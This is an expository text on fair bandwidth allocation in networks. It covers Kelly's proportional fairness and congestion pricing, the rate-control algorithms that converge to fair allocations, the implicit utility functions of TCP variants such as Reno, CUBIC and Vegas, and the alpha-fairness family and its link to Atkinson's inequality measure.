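Kelly preferred a second arrangement. Here user r chooses a payment wᵣ per unit of time instead of a rate, and receives the rate that this payment buys, wᵣ/λᵣ. The USER problem is now to choose the payment that maximises Uᵣ(wᵣ/λᵣ) − wᵣ. The NETWORK problem is to take the payments as given and maximise

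w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + …

within the link capacities. Theorem 2 is that there are payments, prices and rates that solve all these problems at once, with wᵣ = λᵣxᵣ for every user, and that the rates again solve SYSTEM.

We can check this with the three conditions above. The NETWORK problem replaces the utility function with wᵣ ln xᵣ, whose slope is wᵣ/xᵣ. The first condition becomes wᵣ/xᵣ = λᵣ, so each user's rate equals the payment divided by the price of the route. A further unit of payment buys 1/λᵣ units of rate, so the user stops increasing the payment when Uᵣ′(xᵣ)/λᵣ = 1, or Uᵣ′(xᵣ) = λᵣ, which is the condition SYSTEM requires. A user who pays nothing needs separate treatment, because that user's term vanishes from the sum and the NETWORK problem no longer determines the rate. Kelly and Ramesh Johari later corrected the published version of Theorem 2, and Kelly's own version of the paper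 includes the correction.

The operator needs to know the routes, capacities and payments, but not the users' utilities. Suppose Ana and Ben share one link of capacity 10. Ana's utility is 4√x and Ben's is 6 ln x. If the price is 1 per unit, Ana's best payment is 4 and Ben's is 6. The operator then maximises 4 ln x₁ + 6 ln x₂ and gives them rates of 4 and 6. These rates also maximise the true total utility, 4√x₁ + 6 ln x₂. The operator doesn't need to know Ana's utility function because her payment gives it all the relevant information about her preferences.

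The logarithm in the NETWORK problem follows from the rule that users get rates in proportion to what they pay and in inverse proportion to the price of their routes, because a function with slope w/x is w log x plus a constant. The logarithm is therefore not an assumption about how much anyone enjoys bandwidth, and it does not have to be a judgement that the worse-off deserve priority.

Both theorems describe an equilibrium but do not show how a real network would reach it. Kelly and colleagues filled this gap a year later with simple rules for adjusting rates. The theorems also assume that users treat the price as given. Ma, Chiu and colleagues cite a finding by Johari and John Tsitsiklis that total utility can fall up to 25 per cent below its maximum when users consider how their own payments affect the price.

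### The percentage test

Kelly used the NETWORK problem to define a standard of fairness. With equal payments, a feasible list of positive rates x is proportionally fair if, for every feasible list y,

(y₁ − x₁)/x₁ + (y₂ − x₂)/x₂ + … ≤ 0.

When users pay different amounts, the criterion multiplies each user's percentage change in rate by that user's payment. Kelly described this version as proportional fairness of the rates per unit charge, and later papers call it weighted proportional fairness. A user who pays 2 gets the combined rate of two users on the same route who pay 1 each.

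The equal-payment test picks out exactly the allocation with the largest sum of logarithms, as long as the feasible set is convex and some feasible allocation gives everyone a positive rate. Suppose first that x passes the test. The logarithm never rises above its tangent, so

ln yᵣ ≤ ln xᵣ + (yᵣ − xᵣ)/xᵣ.

Summing over users shows that Σ ln yᵣ is at most Σ ln xᵣ plus the sum of the percentage changes. That sum of changes is zero or less, so no feasible y has a larger sum of logarithms than x.

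Now suppose that x has the largest sum of logarithms, and take any feasible y. Because the feasible set is convex, moving a small fraction ε of the way from x to y gives another feasible allocation. The sum of logarithms there is Σ ln(xᵣ + ε(yᵣ − xᵣ)), and its rate of change at ε = 0 is Σ (yᵣ − xᵣ)/xᵣ. If this rate were positive, a small enough step would increase the sum, which is impossible. The rate is therefore at most zero, so x passes the test. The same argument proves the weighted version when every user's term is multiplied by wᵣ.

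Only the second half of the proof needs convexity. For example, if the only options are (1, 2) and (2, 1), both have the largest possible product, but neither passes the test, because switching to the other option raises one party's share by 100 per cent and lowers the other party's by only 50 per cent. Taking turns between the two options solves the problem, as it does with max-min fairness.

The published definition had a strict inequality, "less than zero", which the author's version corrects to "zero or less". Under the strict version, the parking lot would have no proportionally fair allocation. The sum of logarithms is largest when the long flow has a rate of 2 and each short flow has 8. If the long flow's rate then changes by d, and each short flow's by −d to keep the links full, the proportional changes are d/2 for the long flow and −d/8 for each of the four short flows. These add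 up to zero for every d, so a move to any other Pareto efficient allocation fails the strict inequality. The sum of logarithms still distinguishes these allocations, because the logarithm is strictly concave and the test uses only its linear approximation. The sum is 9.01 at the proportionally fair rates and 8.05 when every flow has 5.

### Payments and prices in the parking lot

To find these rates, let every user have the utility ln x. The payment that maximises ln(w/λ) − w is 1, whatever the price, so all five users pay 1. By symmetry the four links have the same price μ. A short flow crosses one link and gets 1/μ, and the long flow crosses four and gets 1/(4μ). They fill each link when

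1/(4μ) + 1/μ = 10,

which gives μ = 1/8. The long flow gets 2 and each short flow gets 8, for a total throughput of 34.

An eleventh unit of capacity on one link would raise the maximum sum of logarithms by 0.118. This is slightly below the shadow price of 0.125 because each additional unit adds slightly less than the one before.

The long flow's user can get more by paying more. Here are the rates if the short flows' users each pay 1 and the long flow's user pays different amounts:

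| Long flow's payment | Long flow's rate | Each short flow's rate | Price per link | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.125 | 34 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0.2 | 25 |
| 16 | 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 16 |

The first row is the allocation with the highest throughput, and the row with a payment of 4 is the max-min fair allocation. Any Pareto efficient allocation that gives everyone a positive rate is proportionally fair for some set of payments. Weighted proportional fairness therefore doesn't select an allocation until we know how the payments are set. Briscoe, an engineer at the telecoms company BT, insists on this point in his polemic *Flow Rate Fairness* (2007). He argues that letting one flow go w times as fast as another would hardly count as fairness if its user could pick w freely.

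The prices can also guide investment. In the parking lot, it is worth adding a unit of capacity to a link if this costs less than about 1/8 per unit of time. MacKie-Mason and Varian noted that revenue from congestion charges could pay for expansion, and that under certain conditions it would be exactly the right amount to spend on it. Shenker and colleagues doubted that it would cover the whole cost of a network, since much of that cost is for building the infrastructure and doesn't depend on capacity. With logarithmic utilities, expansion wouldn't raise revenue at all, because each user pays 1 at any price. If the operator doubled the capacity of every link, the rates would double and the revenue would still be 5.

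### What equal payments buy

The parking lot allocation is fair in the sense that all five users spend the same amount on scarce resources, even though their rates are very different. The long flow uses 2 units on each of four links at 1/8 per unit, which costs 1. Each short flow uses 8 units on one link, which also costs 1. All the links in this network have the same price, so the users also get equal amounts of capacity, 8 units each out of 40.

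When links have different prices, flows that pay the same amount can get different rates. In Le Boudec's network of two links, each with capacity 10, a long flow shares the first link with one short flow and the second with nine. If every flow pays 1, the long flow gets 0.91, the short flow on the first link gets 9.09, and the nine on the second get 1.01 each. The price per unit of capacity is 0.11 on the first link and 0.99 on the second. The short flow on the first link gets about nine times as much as each of the nine on the second because capacity on its link costs about a ninth as much. The long flow gets only 10 per cent less than each of the nine because nearly all of its cost comes from the link it shares with them.

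Briscoe defends this idea most forcefully, under the name "cost fairness". He argues that people generally accept an outcome as fair if everyone covers the costs they impose on others. Nobody expects a person to pay more for electricity because they enjoy a hot shower more than a neighbour enjoys toast made with the same amount. On a network, the cost is the restriction that each user's traffic places on everyone else's. Suppose two users send 200 and 300 kilobits per second into a line that can carry only 450. A tenth of the traffic is excess, so over half a second they cause 10 and 15 kilobits of congestion. Either user could send the same amount when the line is otherwise quiet without causing any congestion.

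Equal data rates do badly by this standard, since two flows with the same rate can impose very different costs. Briscoe also thinks they are a poor measure of benefit, because one bit of a text message may be worth vastly more to its recipient than one bit of video. In Kelly's paper, max-min fairness of rates appears only as a limiting case of SYSTEM, and Briscoe takes this to show that users would need strange preferences to want it. But someone who thinks that the worst-served user has the strongest claim can favour max-min fairness whatever users want for themselves.

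According to Briscoe, Ravi Mazumdar, Lorne Mason and Christos Douligeris had already argued in 1991 that Nash's bargaining solution was a more principled basis for sharing a network than max-min fairness. They applied Nash's product rule to the flows' rates, with no payments. Kelly added the connection to prices, which gives users who don't intend to cooperate a reason to limit their traffic.

Economists had known a similar connection in markets since 1959. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) sets out the result, due to Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale. Buyers with fixed budgets spend them on a fixed supply of divisible goods. When supply equals demand, the allocation maximises the sum of the logarithms of the buyers' utilities, weighted by their budgets. The prices are the multipliers on the supply limits. This is Kelly's second NETWORK problem with budgets in place of payments,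 except that Eisenberg and Gale's buyers can substitute one good for another, while a network user needs the same rate on every link of the route.

### Wealth

The obvious objection is that some people can pay more only because they are richer. SYSTEM adds up utilities measured in money, so it measures benefit by what people would pay. If Ana and Ben share a link of capacity 11 and want it for the same purpose, but Ana pays 10 because she is rich and Ben pays 1, she gets 10 and he gets 1. The unweighted product rule avoids this problem because it ignores the units of utility. In Kelly's system the units matter, because multiplying Ana's utilities by ten raises what she pays, and her payment sets her weight.

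In *Comments on the Usefulness of Simple Best-Effort Traffic* (2008), written partly in response to Briscoe, Floyd and Allman warned that if networks treat traffic differently according to payment, without protecting ordinary traffic, users with more money could starve those with less during congestion. They doubted that most people in the internet community shared the goal of "you get what you pay for". Under Kelly's rule everyone who pays something gets some capacity, so "starve" is a little too strong, though Ben may not find much comfort in a guarantee of one eleventh of a link.

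MacKie-Mason and Varian had answered this objection in advance. They held that the problem is the distribution of wealth, not pricing, and that a government can deal with it by giving poorer users vouchers or lump-sum grants, as the United States does with food stamps. This is a good answer if the government provides this help. If it doesn't, an operator who introduces congestion prices still makes Ben's connection worse, even if the distribution of wealth is the underlying problem.

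Another reply is to keep the prices but replace money with an artificial currency. *Nonstationary Dual Averaging and Online Fair Allocation* (2022) describes a standard method of fair division, competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, in which everyone receives the same budget of such a currency and the market prices follow from that. On a network, this would give everyone the same weight and produce unweighted proportional fairness. But Ana would then always spend her whole budget, because the currency has no other use, and her spending would no longer indicate how much she needs the bandwidth at that moment. SYSTEM's total utility would generally be lower. Letting people save their budget for when they need it most would recover some of this information.

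Briscoe's proposal is a compromise of this kind. Customers dislike unpredictable bills, so he suggests keeping flat monthly fees but limiting how much congestion each fee covers. The provider could enforce the limit over, say, a month. He also suggests that groups could share by their own principles. A university could pay for the congestion its members cause and then divide its allowance equally among students, regardless of what their parents can afford. That would address inequality within the university, but a poor university would still get less than a rich one.

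Equal rates for all flows wouldn't guarantee equality between people either. If Ana and Ben each run one flow on a link of capacity 10, they get 5 each. If Ana opens four flows, she gets 8 and Ben gets 2. Unweighted proportional fairness between flows has the same loophole. But if flows are weighted by payment and Ana and Ben each pay 1, Ana has to divide her payment among her four flows, which together still get 5. Briscoe regards this loophole as fatal to any rule that compares flows. Floyd and Allman accept that enforcement is difficult, but reply that rough equality between flows had worked tolerably on the internet for twenty years and required no new billing arrangements. Conventions also limited the loophole somewhat. For example, under a web standard of the time, browsers were supposed to keep no more than two persistent connections open to any one server.

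### Long routes

The other objection is that users don't choose how many crowded links their data crosses. Someone on a remote island may get a quarter of the rate that a city user gets for the same payment because of where the cables run. Briscoe's principle is most attractive for costs that people could have avoided, such as those of downloading films at the busiest hour. It is less clear why the islander should pay for the network's layout. By comparison, many countries charge the same postage for a letter to an island as for one across town.

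Kelly's model does not charge for distance itself. A route across fifty links has a price of zero if every link has spare capacity. If a user has several possible routes, as in Kelly's original version, traffic uses only those with the lowest total price, so the user pays for a crowded route only when there is no cheaper one. When every route is crowded, the user's traffic leaves less capacity for other people, regardless of who is responsible for the network's layout.

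The long flow's user need not pay its whole bill. Equal rates of 5 require payments of 4 for the long flow and 1 for each short flow, or 8 in all. A uniform charge would be 1.6 per user, with each short flow's user contributing 0.6 to the long flow's bill. This subsidy would have to be restricted to buying bandwidth, because a long-flow user with a logarithmic utility who received it in cash would keep the money and go on paying 1.

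Eleven years after Kelly's paper, Floyd and Allman found no agreement among researchers about how much less bandwidth a flow should get for crossing several congested links.

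## 1998 onwards: rate control that reaches a fair allocation without a central planner

Kelly's 1997 theorems describe mutually consistent payments, prices and rates, but no one on a real network has the information to calculate them. A sender has no count of the other flows on its links, or even of the links on its route. It receives only delayed feedback on whether its own packets arrived.

Senders on the internet were already adjusting their rates on this basis. Low (2017) reports in *Analytical Methods for Network Congestion Control* that in October 1986, before they did so, a 32-kilobit-per-second link between the Berkeley campus and a laboratory 400 yards away became so overloaded that only 40 bits per second got through. Two years later, Van Jacobson published a remedy for TCP (the Transmission Control Protocol), which computers on the internet use to send most of their data. The sender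 speeds up gradually while its packets arrive and slows down sharply when one is lost.

Shakkottai and Srikant (2007), in *Network Optimization and Control*, credit Dah-Ming Chiu and Raj Jain with first treating such rate-control rules as a way to share a link fairly. In 1998, Kelly and colleagues extended the analysis from a single link to networks of any shape and proved that the rates settle at a proportionally fair allocation.

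### Senders that adjust their rates

Suppose each link marks a fraction of the packets crossing it, and this fraction rises with the total traffic on the link. A mark signals congestion, as a lost packet also can. We write μⱼ for the fraction that link j marks and λᵣ for the sum of these fractions along user r's route. If the fractions are small, user r, sending at rate xᵣ, receives about xᵣλᵣ marks per unit of time.

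In the primal algorithm, each sender changes its rate according to

dxᵣ/dt = κᵣ(wᵣ − xᵣλᵣ),

where wᵣ is the user's weight and κᵣ sets the speed of adjustment. The sender raises its rate steadily, in proportion to wᵣ, and lowers it in proportion to the marks it receives. The rate stops changing when xᵣ = wᵣ/λᵣ, which is the rate that a payment of wᵣ buys in Kelly's 1997 scheme, with marks as the price.

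It is not obvious that the rates ever reach this point, since each sender's change alters the marks that others receive. The proof, which Kelly, in *Mathematical modelling of the Internet*, repeats from the 1998 paper, uses a single number that measures the whole network's progress:

V = Σ wᵣ ln xᵣ − Σ Gⱼ(traffic on link j).

The first sum is the weighted proportionally fair objective. The second is a congestion cost, where Gⱼ(y) is the area under link j's marking curve from 0 to y. If user r's rate rises slightly, V changes at the rate

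wᵣ/xᵣ − λᵣ = (wᵣ − xᵣλᵣ)/xᵣ.

The bracket on the right also appears in the sender's own rule. Multiplying this expression by dxᵣ/dt and adding up over all users gives

dV/dt = Σ κᵣ(wᵣ − xᵣλᵣ)²/xᵣ.

Every term is a square multiplied by something positive, so V rises until every bracket is zero. V is strictly concave and has a single peak, so the brackets are all zero only there. The rates cannot drift towards zero or infinity, because V would then fall without limit. The rates therefore converge to the peak of V from any positive starting point, although no sender has access to V or to any other sender's rate. A function that proves stability in this way is called a Lyapunov function.

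Users can also adjust their weights over time. Kelly shows that if each user keeps wᵣ equal to xᵣUᵣ′(xᵣ), the best payment at the current price, the rates converge to those that maximize total utility minus congestion cost. This holds only if users ignore their own effect on the price.

### Three steps by hand

Suppose Ana and Ben share one link, each with a weight of 1, and the link marks a fraction y/50 of packets when the total traffic is y. Ana starts at a rate of 8 and Ben at 1. The link then marks 18 per cent of packets, so Ana receives 1.44 marks per unit of time and Ben 0.18. With κ = 1 and time steps of one unit, Ana's rate changes by 1 − 1.44 = −0.44 and Ben's by 1 − 0.18 = +0.82.

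| Step | Ana's rate | Ben's rate | Fraction marked | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.00 | 1.00 | 0.180 | 1.27 |
| 1 | 7.56 | 1.82 | 0.188 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 7.14 | 2.48 | 0.192 | 1.95 |
| 3 | 6.77 | 3.00 | 0.195 | 2.06 |
| Limit | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.200 | 2.22 |

The rates converge because both senders add the same amount at each step but cut back in proportion to their current rates. The gap between the rates shrinks by the fraction marked, from 7 to 5.74, then 4.66, then 3.77.

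V replaces the fixed capacity limits of the SYSTEM problem with a congestion cost, so the total rate can exceed a link's capacity. Two senders happen to fill a link of capacity 10 exactly, but four would settle at a total of 14.1. A marking curve that rises more steeply near capacity keeps the total closer to the limit. If the marked fraction were 0.2(y/10)⁹, for example, four senders would settle at 10.7.

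But a steep curve makes the senders react more strongly, which can cause instability if they react late. With four senders, the steep curve and steps as long as those in the table, a small error in the total would change sign and grow to 2.7 times its size at every step. This problem does not arise in the proof because it assumes continuous adjustment and instantaneous feedback, which no real network has. Kelly (2003), in *Fairness and stability of end-to-end congestion control*, identifies two threats to stability in practice: strong reactions combined with delay, and the randomness of the signals. The first depends on how a sender increases its rate and the second mainly on how it decreases it, so an engineer who changes either rule to make the shares fairer can accidentally make the network unstable.

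### Links that adjust their prices

The 1998 paper's dual algorithm puts the gradual adjustment in the links. Each link has a price μⱼ, which changes according to

dμⱼ/dt = κⱼ(traffic on link j − qⱼ(μⱼ)),

where qⱼ(μⱼ) is the amount of traffic at which the link would charge μⱼ. The price rises when there is more traffic than this and falls when there is less. Each sender immediately sets its rate to wᵣ/λᵣ. Kelly notes that economists would recognise this as a tâtonnement, a process in which prices move with excess demand until supply and demand match. The dual algorithm settles at the same rates as the primal.

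Low and Lapsley (1999), in *Optimization Flow Control—I*, use a simpler rule with a fixed capacity Cⱼ:

new price = old price + γ × (traffic on link j − Cⱼ),

or zero if this would be negative. Here γ is the step size. Each sender then chooses the rate that maximises its own utility minus the bill at the new prices, as in Kelly's first theorem. Because the capacity limit is exact, the rates converge to the solution of SYSTEM itself, not an approximation with a congestion cost.

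Suppose again that Ana and Ben share a link of capacity 10 and each has the utility ln x, so each sends 1/μ at a price of μ. The price starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.02. Each sends 2, which leaves 6 units idle, so the price falls by 0.12 to 0.38. Each then sends 2.63, and the price falls to 0.285. The next rates are 3.51, 4.43 and 4.93, approaching 5 each at a price of 0.2. Ana and Ben have equal rates from the first step because they face the same price, so only the total has to adjust. In the primal example, the total was nearly right from the start and the shares took longer to adjust.

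The step size matters here too. Low and Lapsley prove convergence for step sizes below a limit, which in this example is 0.04 near the equilibrium. With a step size of 0.05, each error near the right price would be 1.5 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction. The limit falls as routes get longer and as more senders share the busiest link.

Low and Lapsley also studied a more realistic case, in which links and senders update at different times and use out-of-date information. They concluded that the rates still converge if the gaps between updates are bounded and the steps are small enough. Karbowski (2002), in *Correction to Low and Lapsley's article "Optimization Flow Control, I"*, found an error that left their proof of this second theorem incomplete, and proposed a repair.

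The basic algorithm requires links to send their prices to the senders, which the internet had no means of doing. But Low can treat the length of a link's queue, or the delay it causes, as a price, because the queue changes by the same rule as the price. The queue of waiting packets grows by the excess when traffic exceeds capacity and shrinks when traffic is below capacity, but never below zero, so the link updates this price without calculating anything.

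### What TCP maximises without anyone intending it

Jacobson didn't start from a utility function, but we can derive one from his protocol's behavior. At the solution of SYSTEM, each user's marginal utility equals the price of their route. So if we know the rate at which a protocol settles for each price, we know the marginal utility at that rate, and we can integrate it to get the utility function.

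Take the classic version of TCP, known as Reno. The sender limits the number of packets that it has sent but whose arrival the receiver has not yet confirmed. This limit is the window, W. If a packet and its confirmation take a round-trip time T, the sending rate x is about W/T. Each confirmation raises the window by 1/W, or about one packet per round trip. Each loss halves the window. If a fraction p of packets is lost, the average effect on the rate is

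dx/dt = (1 − p)/T² − px²/2.

When losses are rare, the two terms balance at p = 2/(T²x²). The loss fraction p serves as the price, so it also equals the marginal utility, and Low obtains the utility function −2/(T²x). Kelly keeps the factor 1 − p and gets an arctangent, but the two functions differ significantly only when losses are common.

Reno's marginal utility is proportional to 1/x², whereas proportional fairness requires it to be proportional to 1/x. Under Reno, doubling a flow's rate therefore cuts the value of a further unit to a quarter rather than a half, so Reno favours slower flows more than proportional fairness does. In the parking lot example, if all round-trip times were equal, the long flow would get 3.33, between the proportionally fair rate of 2 and the max-min fair rate of 5.

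But the round-trip times would probably not be equal. For a given loss fraction, Reno's rate is inversely proportional to the round-trip time T. If the long flow's round trip takes twice as long as the others', it gets the proportionally fair rate of 2. If it takes four times as long, the long flow gets 1.11 and each short flow gets 8.89. So Reno reduces the long flow's rate once for the congestion on its route, as Kelly's rule would, and again for distance, which does no harm to other users. Neither fairness rule justifies this second reduction, which arises because Reno adds one packet per round trip, so a flow with longer round trips adds packets less often.

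The bias also affects where people build infrastructure. Kelly considers a company choosing between two sites for a cache, which stores copies of popular files. Users reach one site over two short, congested links, and the other over one short, congested link and a long, empty one. The first site gives faster downloads if the long link's round-trip time is more than about two and a half times a short link's, but it uses twice as much of the scarce capacity. Over time, such choices would lead to too much building on short links and too little on long ones.

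Vegas, a version of TCP from 1995, uses queueing delay as its price. Its sender aims to keep a fixed number of its own packets, α, waiting in queues along the route. A flow with rate x and total queueing delay q has about xq packets waiting, so the rate settles where q = α/x. Since α/x is the slope of α ln x, Vegas is proportionally fair with weight α, whatever the distance to the receiver. It therefore had a logarithmic objective two years before Kelly defined proportional fairness. FAST, a later protocol designed from the theory, reaches the same rates more quickly on high-capacity links. According to Low, who led the project and helped found a company to sell it, FAST has carried more than a terabyte of traffic per second since 2014.

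Low proves that the method works for a wide class of protocols. If a sender responds to its own rate and to the sum of the prices along its route, and backs off more as either rises, it maximises some utility function. If senders respond to the highest price on the route instead of the sum, the result is max-min fairness. The long flow in the parking lot would then respond to the price of one crowded link rather than the total for four.

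The model also predicts that doubling every buffer in a network of Reno flows does not reduce losses in the long run. The loss fraction still has to reach the level at which total traffic fits the links, so the buffers fill up again and packets wait longer.

These results don't show that users want what their software maximises. Reno's utility function, −2/(T²x), doesn't describe how much someone enjoys a film, for example. Packet loss, which acts as the price in this model, also doesn't always mean congestion. A radio link can lose packets through interference when it has plenty of spare capacity, and Reno slows down just as if the link were full.

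### CUBIC and BBR

Reno is no longer the usual version of TCP. Linux, Windows and Apple's systems use CUBIC by default, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that sets internet standards, adopted CUBIC as a standard in 2023. After a loss it cuts its window by 30 per cent, then raises it along a cubic curve that depends on the time since the loss and not on the number of round trips. Its average rate is roughly proportional to 1/(T^¼ p^¾). By the same method as before, its marginal utility is proportional to 1/x^(4/3), which is closer to the logarithm's 1/x than Reno's is. The parking lot rates under each protocol are:

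| Rule | Long flow | Each short flow |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional fairness (Vegas, FAST) | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| Reno, equal round-trip times | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Reno, long flow's round trip four times as long | 1.11 | 8.89 |
| CUBIC, equal round-trip times | 2.61 | 7.39 |
| CUBIC, long flow's round trip four times as long | 2.00 | 8.00 |
| Max-min fairness | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The exact match in the fifth row is a coincidence, but CUBIC generally comes closer to proportional fairness than Reno does, although nobody designed it to. On slow or short routes, CUBIC is designed to behave like Reno, so the Reno rows apply.

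The theory fits BBR less well. Google introduced BBR in 2016 and uses it for much of its traffic. A BBR sender estimates the available capacity and the shortest round-trip time, and sends at about the rate these estimates imply. The first version largely ignored losses. Its rate is not a decreasing function of a price shared with other flows, so Low's theorem doesn't give it a utility function.

Mixing protocols causes problems for the utility model even when each protocol has its own utility function. If Reno and Vegas flows share a link, the Reno flows keep filling the queue until packets are lost, while the Vegas flows treat the growing delay as a rising price and slow down. The outcome then depends on the buffer size, which would be irrelevant if all flows responded to the same price. The utility model therefore works well when the flows on a congested link all use the same protocol,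 but much less well when the link carries a mix of protocols such as CUBIC and BBR.

### Flows, people and time

All these protocols divide capacity among flows. Briscoe, whose case for "cost fairness" was discussed with Kelly's prices, argues that the choice of formula doesn't matter, because a flow is only a transfer of data between two programs and isn't entitled to a fair share. Briscoe compares judging fairness by flow to calling food rations fair because all the boxes are the same size, regardless of how many boxes each person gets.

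A user can exploit this in two ways. The first is to open more flows, as Ana did earlier. Routers can't easily prevent this, because internet addresses don't reliably show which flows belong to the same person. Hundreds of customers may share one address, and one customer can use many.

The other way is to send for longer. Briscoe imagines a refugee camp where loaves of bread arrive from time to time, and the people in the queue divide each loaf equally. If one person is in every queue while the others come and go, equal slices are hardly fair, because that person gets more bread overall.

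This second loophole can waste time as well as being unfair. Suppose Ana has 95 units to send and Ben has 5, over a link that carries 10 units an hour. With equal rates, Ben finishes after an hour and Ana after ten. If Ben went first, he would finish in half an hour without delaying Ana, because the link needs ten hours to carry all 100 units either way.

Gibbens and Kelly (1999), in *Resource pricing and the evolution of congestion control*, had already proposed a charge that would deal with both. The network would mark packets at overloaded links and charge a small fixed amount for each mark. In the primal algorithm, a flow of weight 1 settles where it receives one mark per unit of time. If Ana opens four such flows, she pays for four marks per unit of time, and if she sends for ten hours, she pays for ten hours of marks. The charge depends only on the marks, not on how she divides her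 traffic into flows. The monthly allowance that Briscoe proposes could count the same marks.

Briscoe also challenged someone to write a defence of equal flow rates, and a year later Floyd and Allman did. They made practical points about billing and the internet's record, but they also narrowed the claim. They defend only "rough" equality among ordinary flows over the same path, and are happy for networks to add other mechanisms. This leaves open how a long flow should fare against a short one. Floyd and Allman told the standards body's mailing list that they had revised their draft in response to Briscoe's comments. Theirs is a sensible defence of a convention that works tolerably, but it does little to answer the objection that a user can get more capacity by opening more flows.

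In another reply, *why fair sharing?*, posted to a mailing list on network design, Antonov (2007) agreed with most of the attack but objected that internet providers maximise profit, so it makes no economic sense to base sharing on costs alone. This does not show that sharing based on costs is unfair, but it raises a serious doubt about whether it would happen in practice, since Briscoe relies on those same providers to enforce the allowances.

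In *Does TCP Need an Overhaul?*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, Cieslak (2008) thought the whole debate rested on a mistake because fairness was probably never a design goal of TCP. That is at most half right, since Shakkottai and Srikant report that Chiu and Jain's analysis of how senders divide a link influenced some details of Jacobson's algorithm. In any case, a protocol that divides capacity among senders can do so unfairly whatever its designers intended.

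Briscoe's draft expired without becoming a standard. CUBIC and BBR still work flow by flow.

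## 2000 onwards: one family of objectives between total throughput and max-min

When round-trip times are equal, Reno's rates in the parking lot fall between the proportionally fair and the max-min fair ones, although nobody picked them as a compromise. Mo and Walrand (2000), in *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control*, gave engineers a way to choose such compromises deliberately. They defined a family of objectives with one parameter, α, which researchers now call alpha-fairness. The objective is the sum over all parties of

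x^(1−α) / (1 − α), or ln x when α = 1.

The slope of this function at x is 1/x^α, so α sets how quickly a further unit loses value as its recipient gets more. A unit for a party with 2 counts half as much as a unit for a party with 1 if α is 1, and a quarter as much if α is 2. If α is 0 the two count equally, and the objective is total throughput. Kelly's percentage test generalises in the same way. An allocation x is alpha-fair if, for every feasible y,

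(y₁ − x₁)/x₁^α + (y₂ − x₂)/x₂^α + … ≤ 0.

Mo and Walrand also allow each party to have a weight, as Kelly did.

When α is 2, maximising the objective minimises the sum of 1/x across flows, where 1/x is the time a flow needs to transfer one unit of data. Reno maximises the same objective when round-trip times are equal.

When α is above 1, one party's gain can also offset only a limited loss to others. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 1. Under proportional fairness, doubling Ana's share makes up for halving Ben's. With α = 2, halving Ben's share lowers the objective by 1, and increasing Ana's share raises it by less than 1, however much she gets. So no gain to Ana alone can justify halving Ben's share, though gains to enough other people could.

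### The parking lot for any α

Each of the four links has a capacity of 10, so a short flow gets 10 − x₀ when the long flow gets x₀. The objective is highest when a small change in x₀ makes no difference, which means that 1/x₀^α = 4/(10 − x₀)^α. The long flow's rate is then

x₀ = 10 / (1 + 4^(1/α)).

| α | Long flow | Each short flow | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total throughput) | 0 | 10 | 40 |
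| 0.5 | 0.59 | 9.41 | 38.2 |
| 1 (proportional fairness) | 2 | 8 | 34 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 30 |
| 10 | 4.65 | 5.35 | 26.0 |
| Infinity (max-min fairness) | 5 | 5 | 25 |

The choice of α matters here because the flows use different amounts of capacity. Mo and Walrand point out that if several flows with equal weights share a single link, any increasing, strictly concave function gives each an equal share.

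Weights have less influence on rates as α grows. At α = 1, a long flow with sixteen times the weight of each short flow gets a rate of 8. At α = 10 it gets 5.35, and in the limit it gets 5, the same as each short flow. An operator who raises α to move towards max-min fairness therefore gives users less extra rate for paying more.

Kelly had already obtained max-min fairness as a limit in 1997, using the function −(−ln x)^a for rates x below 1. This function is the logarithm when a is 1, and it approaches max-min fairness as a grows. But Kelly's functions do not include total throughput, and the allocation they select depends on the unit of measurement. If the links in the parking lot carry 10 megabits per second and a is 2, the long flow gets 3.6 megabits per second when rates are measured in tens of megabits and 2.4 when they are measured in gigabits. Alpha-fairness selects the same allocation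 in any unit, because multiplying every rate by the same number only multiplies the objective by a constant (or adds a constant, when α = 1), which leaves the ranking of allocations unchanged. Among smooth objectives that add up the same function of each party's rate, only the alpha-fair ones keep the ranking independent of the unit.

### Why the limit is max-min fairness

The proof depends on the ratio of the utility function's slopes at two rates. If one flow has rate x and another has a higher rate y, a small increase in the faster flow's rate adds about (x/y)^α times as much utility as the same increase in the slower flow's rate. This ratio tends to zero as α grows.

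Suppose the alpha-fair allocations approached a limit that was not max-min fair. As in the proof of the bottleneck theorem, we could raise some flow's rate x slightly by taking the same amount from one faster flow on each full link of its path. If there are M full links, the loss is at most about M(x/y)^α times the gain, where y is the lowest rate among the faster flows. For large enough α the loss is smaller than the gain, so the change would raise the objective, contradicting the fact that the alpha-fair allocation already maximises it. Since there is only one max-min fair allocation, the rates must converge to it. Le Boudec proves the result for any family of increasing, concave functions whose slopes have this vanishing ratio.

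At a finite α, enough small gains to better-off parties can still outweigh a loss to the worst-off. Suppose the long flow has a rate of 5 and each of the four short flows has a rate of 6. Raising the long flow's rate slightly and lowering each short flow's rate by the same amount increases the objective only if (6/5)^α is greater than 4, which requires an α above about 7.6. With a thousand short flows, α would have to be above about 38.

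Mo and Walrand asked whether senders could reach these allocations without help from routers. Scott Shenker had argued that feedback about total traffic could not guarantee fairness, but they pointed out that he had considered only a limited class of protocols. In their scheme, each sender estimates how many of its own packets are waiting in queues and adjusts its window to reach a target number. For proportional fairness, the target is the same at any rate, much as in Vegas. For higher α, the target is proportional to 1/x^(α−1), where x is the flow's rate, so with α = 2 a flow at half the rate keeps twice as many packets waiting.

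They simulated the proportionally fair version with five connections of different lengths. The fastest connection got 1.26 times the throughput of the slowest, compared with 3.1 times under Reno. They considered the version for higher α mainly of theoretical interest because its variable queues make it hard to implement.

### Atkinson's measure of inequality

Economists had used the same family of functions for thirty years. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) traces it to Anthony Atkinson, who in 1970 adapted earlier work on people's aversion to risk to measure aversion to inequality. Atkinson's parameter corresponds to α.

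Atkinson defined the equivalent income as the income that, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good as the actual distribution. His index is the fraction by which this income falls below the arithmetic mean. For α = 1, the equivalent income is the geometric mean, so the index is 1 minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the arithmetic mean.

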